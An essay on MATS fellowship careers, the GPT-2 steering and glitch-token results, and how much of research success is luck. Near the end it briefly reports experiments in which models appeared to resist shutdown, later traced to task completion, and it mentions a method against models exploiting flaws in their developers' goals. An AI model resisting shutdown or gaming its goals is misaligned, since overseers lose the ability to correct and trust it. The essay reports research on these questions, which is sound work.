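Lisa Thiergart gives the clearest personal account of a link. She worked on the GPT-2 steering project as a MATS fellow, then became a research lead at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. She is now a senior director at the SL5 Task Force, which works on securing AI systems against the most capable state attackers. "Team Shard helped me break into the AI safety world", she writes in a testimonial in *Team Shard*, Turner and Cloud's call for applicants. She says it gave her connections and a better understanding of how research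 works, and that Turner encouraged her to take her own ideas seriously, a difference she calls "life-changing".

Turner and his co-mentor chose this testimonial for a page that invites people to apply, so it is not a neutral sample of what fellows thought. In it, Thiergart credits the team and doesn't mention the fame of the steering post. She could have gained the same connections and understanding from a project that hardly anyone read. Her account is good evidence that the mentoring mattered to her, but much weaker evidence that the result did.

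The careers of Turner's later fellows support the same conclusion. Alex Cloud and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, who joined him in 2024, both went on to work at Anthropic. Luke Marks, from a later round, joined Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. None of them co-wrote the 2023 steering paper. Cloud also mentored alongside Turner and was lead author of a widely discussed paper on "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. Turner's page shows that his fellows could get such jobs without having contributed to the steering result, but it lists only successes, so readers can't tell from it how often they did.

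This makes it risky to infer much from the Anthropic affiliation that the paper lists for Monte MacDiarmid, another of its authors. Experience with steering would be relevant at a company that studies the internals of its models, but Anthropic also hired people from the same group who had worked on other things.

For the remaining authors, the paper gives little more than their affiliations at the time: Ulisse Mini at MATS, David Udell as an independent researcher, Gavin Leech at the University of Bristol and Juan Vazquez at Arb Research, a research consultancy. None of these affiliations shows that the steering work changed the direction of a career. Writing a much-discussed paper does not automatically lead to a job at a leading AI company.

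Nina Rimsky, who now uses the surname Panickssery, benefited in another way. She was a fellow in the next round of MATS, and her method, contrastive activation addition, built directly on ActAdd. Turner's team had given her a working method with obvious weaknesses to fix and a mentor who knew it well. This clearly helped her research, whether or not it helped her job prospects, and the benefit did not depend on how many people had read the original post.

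## Can a fellow set out to repeat such a success, or was it mostly luck?

Most MATS fellows publish something and stay in the field, but very few produce a result that draws far more attention than is usual at their career stage.

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had jobs or internships in alignment or AI control (ways of keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned), and another 29% did alignment research independently. 68% had published alignment research during or after MATS, most often as a LessWrong post, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme.

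These figures probably make the programme look better than it was. About 85 alumni did not reply, and people whose careers have gone well are more likely to answer a career survey. The true share who had published could be anywhere from 31%, if none of the 85 had, to 85%, if all of them had. The 78% also combines "probably" with "possibly", which is a weak answer. Only 8% said that MATS had made their publication much better.

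The lack of a comparison group is a bigger problem. MATS picks people who already look likely to do research, and 30% of respondents would have come without any stipend. Many participants might have ended up in alignment without the program.

Newer figures have the same gap. In its call for applicants for autumn 2026, MATS counts 527 alumni. It says 80% of those who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded an AI safety start-up that is still active. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* (2026), an unsigned analysis of MATS's records, counts papers instead of relying on a survey. Of the 126 fellows whose latest round was in the fifth or sixth programme, 90 had published at least one paper. Only 12 of the 87 from the ninth had, but they had had about six months to do so. According to a companion analysis of the 2025 MATS alumni survey,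 which drew 123 replies, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

None of these sources gives a count of breakouts, but forum scores, which come from readers' votes, give a rough idea of how rare they are. In July 2026 LessWrong's *MATS Program* page listed about 335 posts connected with the programme. Most scored below 100 and only four scored above 400. SolidGoldMagikarp scored 679 and the GPT-2 steering post scored 442. The other two were a 2024 research post on how language models represent their uncertainty (442) and a 2026 essay about Go players (737). The resulting rate of about 1% is only approximate, because the list includes advertisements and leaves out projects that nobody posted.

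### The programme's odds and the fellow's odds

Suppose that each project has a 2% chance of a breakout, independently of the others. This figure is invented for illustration. In a cohort of 60 projects, the chance of at least one breakout is

1 − 0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.70

If each idea has a 2% chance of producing a famous result, a fellow who tries five has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. The programme can therefore expect a famous result from most cohorts, even though about nine in ten fellows who aim for one will fail. Skill helps, but a fellow whose ideas are each twice as likely to succeed still has only an 18% chance over five attempts.

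Real projects are not independent. When everyone is talking about language models, every project on language models has a better chance of being noticed.

### How much was luck?

Rumbelow and Watkins found the tokens by accident, and their timing was also lucky. OpenAI had released ChatGPT about two months earlier, so reporters wanted stories about it, and any reader could type in the tokens and watch it fail. A year earlier, the same finding about GPT-2 would probably have interested only specialists.

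Rumbelow's other posts from that winter scored much lower on LessWrong. In November 2022 she published two pieces on interpretability, which have scores of 27 each, and her guardian AI idea, which has 16. The token post followed in February and has 679, while the more technical sequel a day later has 114. She had a co-author by then, but her ability can't have changed much in three months, whereas the subject and the public's interest in it had changed.

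Other people were close to each finding. One LessWrong writer had already explored GPT-2's embeddings and come across some of the rare tokens. LessWrong's *Activation Engineering* page lists a December 2022 post, with a score of 29, on finding causal directions in a model's activations. Inference-Time Intervention, which *activation addition* describes as similar work done independently, appeared on the forum on 11 June 2023, four weeks after the steering post. If Turner's team had not posted until the summer, readers might have seen its method as a variant of Inference-Time Intervention.

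Both projects look more repeatable in hindsight than they were, because people study them for having succeeded, and fellows rarely write up odd findings that led to no result.

On the other hand, Rumbelow and Watkins could easily have filtered out the anomalous strings, which got in the way of the method they were building. Instead they tested what the models did with the strings, which the earlier explorer of GPT-2's embeddings had not done. This is good evidence that persistence mattered, because the earlier explorer had much the same opportunity. It doesn't show how often persistence leads to a discovery, since most anomalies turn out to be bugs or already have a dull explanation.

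The steering result owed less to accident, because Turner's team deliberately applied its maze technique to language models. A fellow can plan a step like that, taking a method from a toy setting to one that more people care about. But Turner had been far from sure that it would work, and even a working method might have gone unnoticed.

Skill largely explains why both teams had something worth publishing, but the size of the audience was mostly luck, especially for SolidGoldMagikarp.

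### Team Shard's later record

Turner has since produced well-received work with new fellows, which one lucky result can't explain. Gradient routing controls which parts of a network learn from which data, so that a capability ends up in a known place. In the distillation project, training a fresh model to imitate one that suppresses some knowledge made the suppression harder to undo. Recontextualization is a way to discourage models from exploiting flaws in the goals developers set, without rewriting those goals. The scores below are from July 2026.

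| Work | Posted | LessWrong score |
|---|---|---|
| Maze network | March 2023 | 336 |
| Steering GPT-2 | May 2023 | 442 |
| Gradient routing | December 2024 | 180 |
| Distillation and unlearning | June 2025 | 239 |
| Recontextualization | October 2025 | 145 |

These are high scores for MATS posts, but none of the later posts scored close to the steering post. The record shows that the team reliably does good work, but it is much weaker evidence that the team can produce breakout successes.

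Mentoring is one possible reason. Turner and Cloud each meet every fellow for about 45 minutes a week, on top of a team meeting. This fits the 2024 survey, in which alumni got the most from mentors with more experience and more time to give. But 82% of them rated their peers as the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, compared with 72% for mentorship, so peers may also contribute to a team's success.

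Another possibility is that Turner gets better fellows. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of selection at MATS (2026), and a well-known mentor can expect strong applicants. But in a related analysis, *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, fellows' applications accounted for only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in their mentors' later ratings in three successive programmes. The rest came from other things, such as the project, the fit with the mentor and noise in the ratings. Selection probably explains part of Team Shard's record, but mentors can't reliably tell from an application who will write a breakout paper.

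Reputation matters too, because LessWrong readers can see who wrote a post before they vote. Turner's post about a disappointing attempt to steer Gemini has a score of 104, which may be roughly what a competent write-up gets with his name on it. The later team posts scored higher, so reputation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Assigning fellows to mentors at random would separate the three causes, but MATS matches them by preference.

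### Attention and lasting use

The token post has the higher forum score, but academic researchers have used it less. MATS lists 18 citations for Rumbelow and Watkins's post. Alumni publications average about 60 each (more than 12,300 citations across just over 200 works), though a few heavily cited papers probably raise that average. The figure of 18 understates the post's influence, because academics cite forum posts less readily than papers and the explanation of glitch tokens soon became common knowledge. It also reflects how little work remained once others had automated the search for such tokens.

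MATS gives no citation count for the steering paper by Turner and colleagues, but later researchers used it. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition from it. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, by Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, addresses the difficulty of predicting a steering vector's effects. That paper alone has 61 citations, more than three times as many as the token post.

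People built on the steering work even though its performance was unremarkable. Its simplicity and obvious faults probably contributed more to its influence than any benchmark result. The team has since withdrawn its claim to the best results. In the version on the *activation addition* page, ActAdd reduces toxicity by 20% on a standard set of prompts, compared with 29% for the best competing method. On text from the message board /pol/, the figures are 6% and 37%.

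Some fellows already distinguish between the two kinds of success. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey wanted to do projects that other people would build on, rather than "get some LW upvotes, and then have that result slipped into oblivion."

### What studies of scientific careers add

In 2016 Roberta Sinatra and colleagues put the papers of each of nearly 2,900 physicists in order of publication and found that the most cited one was equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence. Scientists' most cited papers tend to come early in their careers only because that is when they publish most.

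This is the "random impact rule". To explain why some scientists nevertheless have many more hits than others, the team proposed a model that *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) sets out and then criticises:

c₁₀ = Q × p

Here c₁₀ is the number of citations a paper receives in its first ten years. Q stands for ability and is fixed for each scientist, while p is luck, drawn anew for each paper from the same distribution for everyone. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) describes a version with a third variable, the number of works a person produces. Someone who produces more works gets more draws of p, and so has a better chance of getting a very high one.

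In this model, one successful paper is weak evidence of a scientist's Q. Researchers estimate Q from many papers by the same scientist, so that the luck averages out. With only one paper, a high Q with ordinary luck can give the same result as an ordinary Q with great luck.

Even Q may not measure talent. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* points out that the Q-model was tested against a very weak alternative, in which every paper's citations are drawn from one common pool. The paper favours a different explanation, that scientists copy about 80% of their citations from other papers' reference lists, an estimate based on copied misprints. A paper that gets a few early citations then collects more because people copy them, so a small accident can grow into a large difference in success.

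Two other studies suggest that the timing of hits is not entirely random. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) found that a person's best works tend to come close together. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) confirmed the random impact rule for scientists in general, but found that it failed when academics' careers were lined up by the year they received tenure, a permanent post. Incentives and deadlines may therefore affect when good work appears. A fellowship has both, so the rule may not hold exactly there either.

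A 2018 study by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt shows how early recognition can lead to further recognition. They compared young Dutch researchers who had narrowly won a grant with others who had almost the same review scores but missed it. Over the next eight years the winners received more than twice as much research funding, partly because those who missed out applied for other grants less often.

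These studies cover long academic careers and measure citations or funding, so their numbers don't transfer to a twelve-week programme, though the design of the Dutch study does. For summer 2026, MATS put about 63 applicants on a waiting list, and those who never got a place probably differ little from the last people admitted. Following both groups for several years would provide the comparison that the alumni surveys lack. The forum comment *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now* suggests comparing training programmes over time, but differences between their applicants would make the results harder to interpret.

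### What a fellow can copy

Both teams worked cheaply on models that anyone could download, at least at first, and Turner's team could test a new idea in a day or less. Writing a proper paper takes far longer. Gavin Leech, a co-author, lists 190 hours for the steering paper on his *activation addition* page. It makes sense to spend that time only on an idea that has passed several quick tests.

Neel Nanda mentors at MATS and leads a Google DeepMind team that studies the internals of AI models. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he recommended starting with two-week projects instead of reading 20 papers first. Abandoning a project is fine if the researcher learns from it. Five such projects would fit into one MATS programme, though a fellow who finds something good should spend the remaining weeks on it.

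Nanda also advises trying the simplest technique first. When experiments by Palisade Research appeared to show models resisting shutdown to protect themselves, his colleague Sen Rajamanoharan read the models' written reasoning and found that they were trying to finish the maths problems they had been given. The resistance disappeared once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more, and the team ended the project. A more dramatic interpretation would have attracted more attention, but Nanda wants decision-makers to believe his team when it finds a real danger.

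Nanda warns that popular results in his field have often weakened under later scrutiny. One well-known paper seemed to have edited a model's knowledge to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit had only overridden the old fact with a stronger signal, and when the tower had just been mentioned, the model might also give Rome as Barack Obama's birthplace. Nanda's own paper on how networks learn a mathematical task needed two follow-ups to correct its errors, and he says of the last one, "I think I believe the third paper, but I'm not entirely sure". He also thinks that his field attracts too many people compared with other alignment research, so a fellow might do better in a less popular area.

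Turner and Cloud emphasize changing direction more. In a testimonial on their page for applicants, a fellow praises Turner for making it feel safe to have many ideas and "pivot frequently". Ariana Azarbal, from the group that developed recontextualization, writes on Turner's site that she learned to form her own opinions about alignment and turn them into testable hypotheses. Fellows can learn these habits, which are useful even without a breakout success.

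Publishing early helped both teams, because readers traced the tokens to their sources and tested one piece of the steering team's advice. It also makes mistakes public, so an early post should distinguish what the team has tested from what it is guessing.

AI agents that write code and run experiments reduce the work each further attempt takes. At the invented 2% chance per idea, a fellow who tried 30 ideas instead of five would have a 45% chance of a breakout. But other researchers have the same agents, and readers have no more time than before, so the chance per idea would probably fall. The agents will also produce more anomalies than anyone can follow up, and fellows will have to spend more of their time deciding which ones are real.
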